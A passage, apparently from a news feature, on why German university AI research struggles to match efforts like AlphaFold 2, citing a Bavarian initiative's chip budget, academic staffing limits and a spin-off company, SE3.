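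More computing power alone might not have changed this. In May 2026 MCML reported that a new Bavarian AI initiative included more than €50 million for Nvidia chips. At the H200's price of up to $40,000, that would buy more than a thousand chips, several times as many as AlphaFold 2 needed for training. A university would find it harder to keep thirty people on one problem for four years, because doctoral students have to finish and publish. Cremers and two of his former students have since taken the commercial route with SE3, whose latest funding round was led by the venture capital firm Accel.
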